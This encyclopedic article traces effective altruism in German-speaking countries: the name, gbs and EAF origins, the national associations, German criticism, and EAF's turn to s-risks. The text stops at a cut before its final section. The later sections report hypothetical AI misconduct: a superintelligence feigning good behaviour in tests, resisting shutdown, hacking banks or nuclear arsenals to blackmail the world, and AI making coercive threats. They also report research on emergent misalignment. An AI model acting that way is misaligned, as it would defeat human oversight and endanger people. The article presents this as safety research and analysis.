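# "Effektiver Altruismus": effective altruism in the German-speaking countries

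## The German name and the groups that have used it

Effektiver Altruismus is the German name of effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then act on it. Philosophers such as Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord influenced the movement as it took shape in the 2000s. Its English name dates from 2011, according to an encyclopedia entry reproduced by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Followers in both languages call it EA. Many of them give away a fixed share of their income, commonly a tenth, and some choose a career by how much good the work or the salary will do.

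Much of this consists of comparing charities. *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung* (von Schnurbein 2021) repeats a standard example from Singer before criticising the movement. Training one guide dog for a blind person in the United States costs about $40,000. The same money pays for some 800 operations in Africa that prevent blindness, at $50 a person, so an effective altruist pays for the operations.

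Some followers apply the same reasoning to the far future, and three of their terms recur in the history of the German-speaking movement. An existential risk (existenzielles Risiko) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and German speakers have argued over what to call it. The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, or Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), first coordinated the German-speaking movement and later became a London-based research organisation focused on s-risks.

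### A word-for-word translation

The German name translates the English one word for word, with *effektiv* for "effective" and *Altruismus* for "altruism". The adjective's ending changes with its place in the sentence. The name is *Effektiver Altruismus* when it stands alone, *der effektive Altruismus* after the article, and *für Effektiven Altruismus* in the name of the foundation Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (EAF). German capitalizes all nouns, but capitalizes adjectives only when they belong to a proper name, so a capital E marks the phrase as the name of a particular movement rather than a description of a way of being altruistic. EAF used the capital in *Der Effektive Altruismus*, a flyer from the winter of 2017–18. Singer's German translator used the small letter, and von Schnurbein uses both in one article.

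Dated sources show the German name in use by 2014 and in book titles by 2016. The earlier date comes from the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's web page *Effektiver Altruismus*, which mentions that a poker players' charity called Raising for Effective Giving started "in July of this year", meaning July 2014. In 2016 Suhrkamp published Jan-Erik Strasser's translation of Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* as *Effektiver Altruismus* (Singer 2016), making the movement's name the main title, whereas in English it had appeared only in the subtitle. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) also came out in German in 2016, as *Gutes besser tun*, with *effektiver Altruismus* in the subtitle. The name still needed explaining. Singer's book takes a definition from the English Wikipedia and describes it as only just catching on. ZEIT ONLINE's *Daten gegen Armut* introduced readers to a new movement of "so-called"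 effective altruists.

Strasser translated more thoroughly than the activists, who had read the English material first and kept many of its terms. He rendered "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job in order to donate most of the pay, as *Verdienen, um zu spenden*, and formed an adverb, *effektivaltruistisch*, for the way such a person acts. He left "warm glow givers", the psychologists' term for people who donate to feel good, in English. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's page uses the German name for the idea but calls the foundation's own project "Effective Altruism (EA)", and it also uses *Impact*, *Rationalitäts-Skills* and "room for more funding". EAF's flyer uses *Impact* too.

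The only real difficulty with the name is its adjective. In careful German, *effektiv* means achieving the intended effect, while *effizient* means doing so at a low cost relative to the result. A drug that cures every patient for a million euros each is *effektiv* but probably not *effizient*. Since the movement ranks charities by the good they do per euro, *effizient* would be the accurate word. For this reason, the philosopher Lumer (2021), in *Wie effizient sollen Altruisten handeln?*, calls the name a deliberate misnomer. He says the same of the English "effective", so the inaccuracy came from the original name.

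Lumer's own figures suggest that the difference between *effektiv* and *effizient* matters. He started from an estimate by GiveWell, the American charity evaluator, that mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation save a life for about $5,500. He converted this into the cost of one year of life at the average well-being of a rich country, and got €195. The same calculation gave €1,468, about seven and a half times as much, for a children's village in Guatemala that he supports himself, where street children live, go to school and learn a trade. Welfare payments in the United States came out some 300 times as expensive as the nets. All of these projects are *effektiv* in the ordinary sense, and the village fails only when judged on efficiency. Lumer regards efficiency as a basic demand of reason, but the result still troubles him, and he compares it with the privatisation of state railways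 and the outsourcing of cleaners in public buildings. The name *effizienter Altruismus* would have invited that comparison from the start, while hardly anyone objects to help that works.

### Secular humanists and sentient beings

The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (gbs), a German think tank for secular humanism, gave the German movement an early home. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2014*, is mostly about campaigns against the privileges of church employers and for the right to assisted suicide. It also records the launch of a Swiss branch, gbs Schweiz, before about 300 guests at the University of Zurich on 8 April 2014. The two organisations then started a joint project on effective altruism. At the end of 2017, gbs handed the project over completely to EAF, which had grown out of the Swiss branch.

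This origin influenced the definition. The English definition refers to benefiting "others" without specifying who they are. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung defined the aim as improving the lives of as many *empfindungsfähige Wesen* (beings capable of feeling) as possible, which the foundation's own English version, *Effective Altruism*, translates as "sentient beings". This definition includes pigs for the same reason it includes people, so nobody has to argue for animals as a special case.

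On the same page, gbs therefore recommended Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities by cost, alongside GiveWell's charities against worms and malaria. Animal Charity Evaluators had found at the time that persuading people to eat less meat spares animals at a fraction of what a shelter spends on each one. The page also promoted Sentience Politics, a Swiss project that kept an English name and had to explain it to German readers. Citing some 60 billion animals slaughtered each year, Sentience Politics launched popular initiatives for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens. By then, gbs was already campaigning to write basic rights for great apes into the German constitution, and donations that still arrive for its old EA project now go to that campaign.

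EAF kept the wording. In its flyer, it promises to consider all sentient beings, whatever their species, and describes the goal as a life free of suffering for all of them. Outsiders have not always noticed how central this was to the German-speaking branch, which began with concern for animals rather than adding it later. Von Schnurbein, for example, writes that some effective altruists "even" go so far as to include animals, as though this were an eccentric extension of a movement about human poverty.

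The emphasis on animals at least partly outlasted the organisations that introduced it. When organisers surveyed the German local groups in 2020, animal suffering was one of the two most common topics, coming up in 8 of 25 groups, while 9% of effective altruists worldwide named it as the most important cause. The two numbers measure different things, and the organisers warned that groups may give talks on whatever is easiest to present. But *You (yes, you!) can do a lot of good in the world* (Stainer, 2025) advertises a beginners' course that still aims to help "people and animals".

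### The German groups after EAF

EAF stopped supporting local groups at the start of 2019 to concentrate on research, which left Germany without a national organisation like those in the Netherlands, France and Norway. That July, Herwix, a doctoral student in Cologne, described the practical problems in *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network focused on Community Building* (2019). A group of students who wanted to hold a workshop had no bank account, so grants from abroad went to someone's private account. When the founder of a group moved away for a job, the group often fell apart. Herwix and six other organisers proposed an association with a shared website and bookkeeping. They also thought the movement could grow in Germany, where only 185 people had filled in its 2018 survey. At the British or Norwegian rate, about 370 more would have done so.

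The Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland e. V. (NEAD), a registered, member-run association under German law, was founded on 5 October 2019 at a retreat in Cologne. NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* describes two interviews of 20 to 30 minutes each for prospective members, meant to check that they shared the movement's principles. Of those admitted, only "coordinators", who had committed themselves to particular tasks, could vote in the general assembly.

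NEAD soon rethought its structure and relaunched in June 2020. In the months before, two of its members interviewed the coordinators of every local group they knew of. *EA in Germany* (Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn, 2020) reported 25 active groups with about 150 active members and roughly 300 in all. Six groups doubted that they would last, and only eight had regular contact with any local organisation outside the movement. Germany had one paid organiser, in Berlin, funded by a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's international support organisation. With a little advertising, a talk on AI could draw about 80 people, far more than an introduction to effective altruism or a talk on animal suffering.

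The interviewers asked their questions in German, with one exception, and published the answers in English, which was normal. The EA Forum's page *Effective Altruism in German* collects posts in German and about the German-speaking community. Most of the titles are in English, including those of nearly all the national association's plans and reports. Funders and colleagues abroad could read these, and evidently so could the Germans who took part, but newcomers without good English had less they could read.

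By January 2023 the national association was publishing its strategy under the name EA Germany, in German Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland (EAD). Its plan for 2025 is fairly cheerful in tone but cuts back the association's work. Effective Altruism Germany (2025) reported fewer applications for its introductory course. Its last retreat for organisers drew 16 people, down from 20 to 30 at earlier ones, and attendance at its monthly call had fallen from about 15 to fewer than ten. EAD handed the course and most support for local groups to CEA. It would now advise a smaller circle of committed people individually and address a new audience, the holders of scholarships from the *Begabtenförderwerke*, Germany's foundations for gifted students.

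According to the same plan, EAD held 77 individual advice calls in 2024. It also acted as the legal employer of 12 people in Germany whose salaries came from international EA funders. It kept 6% of each grant to cover its costs, but was not sure that this employment service was worth offering. Its most solid success is EAGxBerlin, a conference it has organised since 2022.

The plan mentions language twice, both times in passing. EAD had paid attention to translating articles on the movement's causes into German but had hardly advertised the translations. And although the general programme could go to an international organisation that works in English, EAD kept its own contact person for members in personal difficulty. CEA offers the same service, but EAD kept its own partly because people in distress prefer to speak their native language.

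Niels Doehring, a former neuroscientist who organised EAGxBerlin in 2025, has since taken over as director from Sarah Tegeler. He wants more in-person events in Berlin, according to Doehring and Milli. Their invitation to a talk on his plans directs beginners to the German web domain that EAF once printed on its flyer. EAF's Berlin association is no longer active. Switzerland and Austria have their own national groups, EA Switzerland and EA Austria. EAD planned to consult them every quarter so that the three would stop duplicating each other's work.

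Donations go through a separate platform, Effektiv Spenden ("donate effectively"), which recommends charities to German-speaking donors and passes their money on. From its first weeks, NEAD cooperated with the platform. Von Schnurbein cites a 2020 study that put donations by EA criteria in Germany at about €11.3 million, roughly 0.1% of a donation market of €11.7 billion.

### Who decides what is effective

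For its size, effective altruism has attracted a good deal of German criticism, much of it aimed at the word "effective". Selle (2020), in a study for the Maecenata Institut in Berlin, describes it as a philosophy from the English-speaking world in which giving money is the main instrument and effectiveness the main concern. Von Schnurbein, who directs the centre for philanthropy studies at the University of Basel, argues that ordinary donors cannot establish that effectiveness themselves. Measuring and comparing charities takes expertise, so the choice passes to those who have it, and he speaks of an "altruistic dictator" who decides for everybody which programmes deserve support. He adds that the movement recruits at universities and offers career advice that is of little use to a cleaner or a craftsman.

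"Dictator" is too strong a word for GiveWell, which publishes recommendations that anyone may ignore, as nearly all German donors do. The better complaint is about whether an outsider can check the experts' work. In July 2019 Lumer tried to find the calculation behind GiveWell's figure for mosquito nets. The links led him partly in circles and finally to an archive server that did not respond. A year later he found a short spreadsheet that he thought incomplete and hard to follow. He called this unacceptable for an organisation that criticises other charities as opaque.

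The experts who recommended treatment against intestinal worms had good reasons, but the recommendation was less certain than donors knew. The gbs page of 2014 featured the treatment prominently, claiming that €200 would protect several hundred children and that treated children would later earn 23% more. Von Schnurbein traces the enthusiasm to a 2004 study from a region where worms were unusually common and aggressive. Later studies confirmed the special effects only in part or not at all. The treatment is cheap, but it achieves less where there are fewer worms.

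His most serious criticism is that effective altruism does not address the causes of poverty. He argues that soup kitchens eased poverty in nineteenth-century Europe but economic growth ended it, and that Africa likewise needs institutions, political participation and human rights as well as mosquito nets. Schleidgen and Wolkenstein (2026) raise both worries again for a general audience in *Helfen*, the 20 November 2026 episode of their podcast Dissenspflege. They ask who has a say in what counts as effective, and whether private donors should step in when states fail.

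The movement has replied to the first worry mostly by weakening its claim. In a debate with von Schnurbein that Vontobel (2019) published in Switzerland, an advocate of effective altruism granted that effectiveness may not be the only criterion. The advocate argued that it still deserves more weight than people give it, and that there are limits to how much closeness should count. If the same resources could either help one acquaintance or save a hundred lives in poor countries, the hundred should come first. This position is sensible and answers the caricature that effective altruists must never help a neighbour, but it does not address who should measure effectiveness.

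The German-speaking movement has a stronger case than its critics allow on the second worry, that private donors stand in for the state. The gbs page already recommended funding jobs at campaigning organisations, on the grounds that they can remove the political and economic causes of suffering. In 2016 EAF launched a popular initiative in Zurich that asked the city to spend more on development aid. Nearly 70% of voters approved it in 2019, as von Schnurbein himself reports, and the city's yearly contribution was to rise from three or four million francs to about eight million. This is almost the reverse of what the critics fear. But the initiative also demanded that the money meet standards of effectiveness, economy and transparency, so although voters settled the amount, someone still has to judge which projects qualify.

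## The foundation in Basel and Berlin and its turn to s-risks

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) grew out of two small associations in Basel, GBS Switzerland (the local branch of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung) and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). They paid for the same projects jointly, partly because EACH could offer donors a tax deduction slightly sooner. Some large early gifts therefore went to EACH, and it hired some of the staff. According to EAF's transparency page, GBS Switzerland transferred all its money and activities to the new foundation in November 2015, and EACH dissolved on 15 December.

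The new body in Basel was a *Stiftung* in the legal sense, an endowed foundation without members, supervised by a federal authority in Bern. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists its sister organisation in Berlin, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus e. V., as a registered association, which German readers could tell only from the "e. V." in its name. The English name omits this abbreviation and covers both bodies.

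The foundation's charter is in German, with a certified English translation. Its purpose clause adopts the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's concern for *empfindungsfähige Wesen* (sentient beings) and lists four fields: evidence-based poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and a responsible approach to *Zukunftstechnologien* (future technologies). The last two fields are broad enough to cover nearly everything EAF's researchers did later, although the clause doesn't mention AI or s-risks. The founder also reserved the right to change the purpose.

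EAF took over the poker players' charity Raising for Effective Giving, the animal campaign group Sentience Politics and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to reduce suffering in the long run. Volunteers had founded FRI in July 2013, and it had no expenses that year, according to the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), as FRI has been called since 2020. A fourth project, outreach, covered talks, local groups and publicity. EAF also passed donations on to charities abroad, so that donors could deduct them from their taxes at home.

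### Where the money went

In 2015 this last service was by far the largest expense. EAF and its predecessors spent CHF 1,119,338, of which 65% went to grants and 6.5% to FRI. A year later the board gave FRI half of the donations it was free to distribute.

| Swiss francs | Spending, 2015 | Unrestricted donations, 2016 | Earmarked donations, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 72,261 | 438,622 | 52,394 |
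| Outreach | 131,413 | 279,592 | 50,672 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,431 | 90,630 | 134,687 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 75,166 | 69,073 | 134,621 |
| Grants to other charities | 728,067 | – | – |
| Total | 1,119,338 | 877,918 | 372,375 |

The jump from 6.5% to 50% overstates the change because the two figures measure different things. The 6.5% is a share of all spending, including grants that EAF only passed on, while the 50% is a share of only the new income that donors had not earmarked. Without the grants, FRI's share of spending in 2015 was 18%. Its share of all donations to the four projects in 2016, earmarked or not, was 39%. These two figures are still not perfectly comparable, but they suggest that research roughly doubled its share in a year.

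Donors who earmarked their gifts gave 14% of that money to FRI and over 70% to the poker players' charity and the animal campaigners. The board considered donors' preferences when it divided up the remaining, unearmarked money, but the turn to research seems to have come mainly from the people running the foundation.

They continued the other work for a time. At the end of 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2017) still described itself as a Berlin charity that raised funds, built the German-speaking community and did research on s-risks. It planned for 11 to 16 full-time posts.

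### Why suffering, and why AI

FRI had published its reasons in English in the autumn of 2016. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects to the term "existential risk" because it puts human extinction and a universe full of misery in the same category, although many people would think the misery far worse. A risk can also be an s-risk without threatening humanity's prospects. If some event added 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, humanity would still be flourishing, but the unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by a factor of about a million billion.

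Whether preventing extinction is good then depends on what the essay calls a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. For someone who holds that it takes a hundred units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering, saving humanity does good only if the future will contain, in expectation, more than a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. FRI compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where a few win utopia and some win horrors. In this comparison, people with a high exchange rate should spend less on tickets and more on removing the horrors from the draw.

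FRI accepted that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering, perhaps by a lot, if one weighs the two equally. But it rejected the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists had given in private, because nobody can be that confident about the far future.

Two months later, FRI's Lukas Gloor made the case for prioritizing AI. His essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) calls AI "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future. It argues that most of the good people do fades as societies change or collapse, but an AI system much more intelligent than humans would protect its own goals and might stay in control for millions of years, so whoever influences those goals now influences everything that follows. Such a system would probably also spread into space for resources, and its machinery might include minds that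 suffer, such as robot workers or simulated animals in experiments on evolution.

This followed naturally from the foundation's German definition. If *empfindungsfähige Wesen* includes pigs, it also includes software that can feel. Gloor argued that disregarding a mind because of the material it runs on is discriminatory, just as animal advocates object to disregarding one because of its species. This assumes that a computer could feel. Gloor argued that the main theories of mind allow it, at least in some circumstances, and that even a small chance of being wrong about so many minds would matter a great deal.

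### Is it too speculative?

Many people, including Max Daniel of FRI, first react to s-risks by thinking that suffering on other planets, in minds that do not exist yet, is no basis for spending donations. Daniel admitted this in a talk to effective altruists in Boston, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He also answered the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should obey God because hell would be terrible, however unlikely it is. Daniel said that Pascal had no evidence for one hell over any other, whereas worries about s-risks rest on current science and on technologies that researchers expect. He concluded that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction through AI.

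FRI also pointed out that many different scenarios lead to an s-risk, and that people tend to underestimate how these chances add up. If twenty independent scenarios each had a 2% chance, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one happening. The arithmetic is correct, but FRI had no reliable estimates of the probabilities, and if each were 0.002%, the total would be tiny. FRI's reply is therefore most persuasive to people who already take extinction through AI seriously but have not thought about suffering.

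Vinding was not one of them, though he too wants above all to reduce suffering. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argues that most talk of superintelligence is confused. Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in general, but the word also means cognitive abilities, which can increase without a corresponding increase in power over the world. Vinding wanted more research into what to prioritise before altruists settled on AI.

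Another objection is that s-risks are real but preventing extinction should come first. If happiness and suffering count equally and the future will probably be good, losing that future is the greater harm. FRI called this a valid concern but replied that hardly anyone was working on s-risks, so there might be easy progress to make, and that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than achieving the very best one. This is a reason for some people, though hardly everyone, to work on s-risks. FRI did not ask everyone to do so, and it urged its supporters to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction.

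### From suffering to conflict

An AI system indifferent to people has no obvious reason to make anyone suffer, unless it could gain something from a compassionate opponent by threatening to do so. It may then carry out the threat so that later threats are believed. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation suggested that such threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Its researchers therefore turned to the question of why rational opponents fight when both would do better to settle, which political scientists had long asked about states.

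Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, takes an example from the literature on war. Two countries want a territory worth *d* to each of them, and neither will divide it. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*. War is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a computer simulation of the war and let the simulated winner have the territory, their expected gains rise to *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*. With *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, the expected gains are 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 20.

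So an indivisible prize is not enough to explain a war. Clifton finds it more plausible that the sides cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, or that each has private information and a reason to bluff. AI might help with both problems, since programs may be able to inspect each other's workings and bind themselves to a promise, but they could bind themselves to a threat in the same way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might rush to commit themselves like this. Such a commitment only works if the other side can see it, so he asks when greater transparency would prevent the rush and when it would make things worse.

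People can want to prevent such conflicts without holding any special view about suffering, so the subject suited a group that needed allies. By EAF's account, people working on s-risks and people working on existential risks had seldom collaborated until 2018. EAF responded by doing less public advocacy for its moral views and more research. In 2019 it agreed on guidelines for writing about the long-term future with Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. In its version, EAF encouraged authors with pessimistic views to mention moral uncertainty and to avoid anything that might inspire violence. In his, Beckstead asked other authors to mention flawed futures and s-risks.

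A reader of EAF's plans thought the exchange was uneven, because people focused on suffering were to present the best arguments against their own ethics, while the others only had to mention outcomes they already considered terrible. EAF replied that balanced arguments would convince more people, which may well be true but does not make the exchange even. EAF also expected the guidelines to interest major funders, and in the same year Open Philanthropy granted EAF $1 million over two years.

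### London and a new name

By then EAF had given up its original task. CLR dates the handover of its German community work to 2018, but EAF's own review of 2019 places it in that year. EAF's *Our plans for 2019* (late 2018) announced that the foundation would transfer most of the work to CEA, to a network for local groups called LEAN and to the groups themselves. So EAF decided on the handover in 2018 and carried it out in 2019. When NEAD launched in the autumn of 2019, its founders wrote that EAF had officially withdrawn about a year before, which matches the date of the announcement.

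None of the recipients was a national organisation for Germany, and in August 2019 EAF realised that it should have prepared the change better. It did some extra work on the transition that autumn and listed the episode among its mistakes of the year.

EAF also moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in late 2019, to be near researchers there and in Oxford and to attract and keep staff more easily. It lost its free office space in the move, and some supporters felt it had not thought the decision through. EAF admitted it had explained itself badly. For 2020 it budgeted $994,000 and the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff.

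On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF stopped using its own name in public. The staff and their supporters had collected more than 600 candidate names. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" had sounded confusing and grandiose for a small group that also made grants and advised people on careers. British law also protects the word "institute". The staff left "suffering" out of the new name, even though reducing it was the group's whole purpose, because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. They put it in the tagline instead and hoped that "risk" would convey some of the same concern.

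The EAF name no longer fitted because the foundation had chosen it to coordinate the German-speaking movement. People in Britain could also easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The German name had never caused this confusion, but by now it was of little use to a group that recruited and published in English. It remained in the foundation's legal name because changing that would have meant more work.

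### After the foundation

CLR's operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. EAF supported the charity through 2022 and then had little left to do. The Swiss foundation has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024, under the name "Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus in Liquidation", according to EAF's legal notice. The Berlin association has been inactive since 2025.

At about the same time, some of CLR's own researchers came to doubt its work. Jesse Clifton, who had written the agenda on conflict and become executive director, resigned as director in January 2025. He had come to believe that "we are clueless about the sign" of work against s-risks (Clifton 2025, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*), meaning that nobody can tell whether it reduces suffering on balance or adds to it. Making threats more credible, for example, might prevent some conflicts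 and worsen others. The three other researchers on his conceptual team had reached a similar view, though the rest of the staff and the board had not.

This objection is more damaging than the old one about speculation. FRI could answer that an unlikely catastrophe still deserves some effort, but that answer fails if the effort is as likely to do harm as good. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and decided to carry on, without claiming to have refuted them. CLR now has a research programme on "strategic readiness", aimed at establishing when an intervention is safe enough to attempt. Clifton took up part-time work on grants for animal welfare, one of the foundation's original causes. He thought this work more likely to be justified, but was not sure that it avoided the same problem.

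Taylor left in August 2025 for Forethought, another research organisation, and Cook has led CLR since. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page, Taylor and Clifton still sit on its board. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the researchers who had shared Clifton's doubts, leads the work on bargaining.

Much of the research now consists of experiments with language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes work on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in general. The center's researchers contributed to the original paper on it and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer explicitly asks the model for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it on request rather than as part of its character. The researchers also investigated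 whether training on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss makes a model spiteful.

In 2017 Daniel considered evil intent a tiny part of the problem and thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI that wanted suffering for its own sake. The experiments show that training can produce malice that nobody asked for, though they do not show that he was wrong. In 2026 CLR narrowed this line of research to malevolent personas.

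The other line, which continues Clifton's agenda, concerns "safe Pareto improvements", changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, whatever the outcome. The simulated war is a simple example, since both countries avoid the damage of fighting, whichever wins. CLR wants AI companies to make their systems more likely to use such methods. It discussed proposals at a workshop in February 2026, published a new agenda in April and has begun testing whether models make rash commitments that would rule out these methods.

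CLR had 17 employees in 2024 and spent £2.36 million, against an income of £2.31 million, according to Open Charities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*. Its institutional funders include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Macroscopic Ventures, which CLR's co-founder Jonas Vollmer also co-founded. For 2026, CLR sought another $400,000, mainly to hire researchers and a community coordinator. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that a shortage of people was holding back the work on bargaining, and advertises a four-week online course in August, partly to find more.

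## The 2015 paper on AI and the German vocabulary of AI risk

About a year before FRI explained in English why it worked on s-risks, EAF made a broader case about AI in German. Its discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* ("Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks"), came out on 12 November 2015 and was written for politicians and the general public (Mannino, Althaus et al., 2015). Four of the six authors worked for the foundation: its co-president Adriano Mannino and the researchers David Althaus, Jonathan Erhardt and Lukas Gloor. The others were Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who works on consciousness. Eight professors at German and Swiss universities, most of them computer scientists, endorsed the main points.

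The paper starts with the technology of its time. In the American stock market crash of 2010, trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and some major shares lost over 90% of their value within minutes before recovering. There might be no recovery from a similar failure in a military system. On automation, the paper cites an estimate that machines could probably take over 47% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years. It discusses superintelligence only after these topics, and defines it as an intelligence superior to ours in every respect, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills.

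### From open goals to precaution

The argument about superintelligence relies on defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, a definition that Vinding later disputed. On this definition, a very intelligent system could have any goal, and whoever builds it gives it one, whether they mean to or not. Human ethical goals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so it would be a mistake to expect a superintelligence to care about ethics just because intelligent people often do.

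Some critics had objected that giving an AI human values amounts to enslaving it. Mannino and colleagues reply that this assumes the AI had a "true" goal before anyone built it. They add that parents also shape their children's values and have a duty to do so. This reply works for an AI that has not been built yet, but less well for an existing one, because they also point out that changing an AI's goal can be as bad for that goal as destroying the AI. Developers now routinely retrain existing models, so if such a model had preferences of its own, the objection would need a better answer.

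Although an AI's final goals are open, some of its intermediate aims are predictable. Whether a machine is built to prove theorems or sell shoes, it would do better if it kept running, kept its goals, became more intelligent and acquired more resources. An AI that improves itself gets better at improving itself, so its intelligence might grow very quickly. If its goal assigns no value to the welfare of beings that can suffer, it will harm them wherever doing so helps it reach that goal.

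A superintelligence could be hard to switch off, according to the 2015 paper, because it would expect the attempt and behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to prevent it. It might, for example, break into banks or nuclear arsenals through unknown security holes and blackmail the world. If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals.

The last step in the argument is that expensive precautions are worth taking even against unlikely events if enough is at stake, and that a failure with a superintelligence might leave no second chance. The paper concludes that AI should be a global priority if its scenarios have a more than infinitesimal probability.

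That threshold is far too low, since almost any imaginable catastrophe would pass it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise this kind of reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that examines the social effects of automated systems. They argue that no present concern can compete once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by practically endless future generations. They add that such probabilities are only personal judgements, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss. The second point is weaker, because people often have to act on judgements about events that have never happened.

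The 2015 paper also cited a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, most of whom thought that AI would probably reach human level by the middle of the century. If they are even roughly right, ordinary prudence is enough to justify spending money on precautions, without an argument from tiny probabilities.

### Ethics committees for machines

Most of the paper's recommendations are moderate. The law should require manufacturers to invest more in safety and to make their systems predictable, transparent and hard to manipulate. Researchers applying for grants should explain the safety aspects of their projects, and governments should consider a basic income for people who lose out to automation. The paper also recommends international research modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to reduce the risk of an arms race. It rejects a ban on risky research because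 a ban would drive the work to countries with lower standards.

Their most unusual proposal is that ethics committees should supervise research on AI that could suffer, as they already do for animal experiments. Metzinger supplied four conditions for suffering, all of which a machine would have to meet:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a phenomenal self-model, meaning that it experiences itself as someone.
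3. It can represent frustrated preferences within this self-model, as its own.
4. The self-model is "transparent", so that its content feels irrevocably real and the system has to identify with it.

As far as anyone knows, a chess program that loses a game does not meet the first condition. Metzinger (2015) explained in a German newspaper that, for the third condition, the machine need not fully understand its preferences, as long as it wants a bad state to end and not to return. In the fourth condition, "transparent" means almost the opposite of what it means in demands for transparent AI. People can see how a transparent AI works, whereas a system with a transparent self-model cannot recognize that the self-model is a model.

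Mannino and colleagues thought it at least conceivable that many sufficiently complex computers would be able to suffer, but they proposed committees only for research involving brain-like ("neuromorphic") computers or simulated creatures. Today's language models are neither, so the committees would have had no say over them.

### Reception and forecasts

The paper came out at the same time as the *Digital-Manifest*, an appeal by other academics against surveillance and manipulation through data. Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich helped write the manifesto and also endorsed EAF's paper. Metzinger (2017) discusses the paper in an interview titled *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Fukushima of artificial intelligence"). The comparison suits a paper that ranks the risks of AI above those of nuclear technology, and it has particular force in Germany, where the government sped up its exit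 from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident.

Metzinger later raised similar concerns in the EU's expert group on AI, with little success. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that industry representatives had blocked the more serious ethical approaches early on. One of his failed proposals was a chair in the applied ethics of AI at every European university.

The 2015 paper was too optimistic about Watson, IBM's quiz-winning program, which it praised as a diagnostician. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. The paper also predicted that surgery and creative work such as public relations and fashion design would be among the hardest to automate. Language and image models have since taken on a good deal of writing and design, while surgery still needs human surgeons. It is too early to judge the paper's forecast of mass unemployment, which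 covers 2025 to 2035.

The 2015 paper now looks cautious on superintelligence. It argued that it was wrong to dismiss the subject as science fiction, and that AI would probably surpass humans by 2100 as far as humans surpass chimpanzees. It took the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself from a 1965 article. By October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expected to reach this stage itself, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Eine Wette darauf, wem die Zukunft gehört* (2026). The paper was also right about the arms race, at least among companies. It named only one organisation in the world, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, as giving top priority to the technical problems of AI safety. Loi and colleagues put the funding for such research from Open Philanthropy alone at $336 million.

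### Translated, borrowed and missing words

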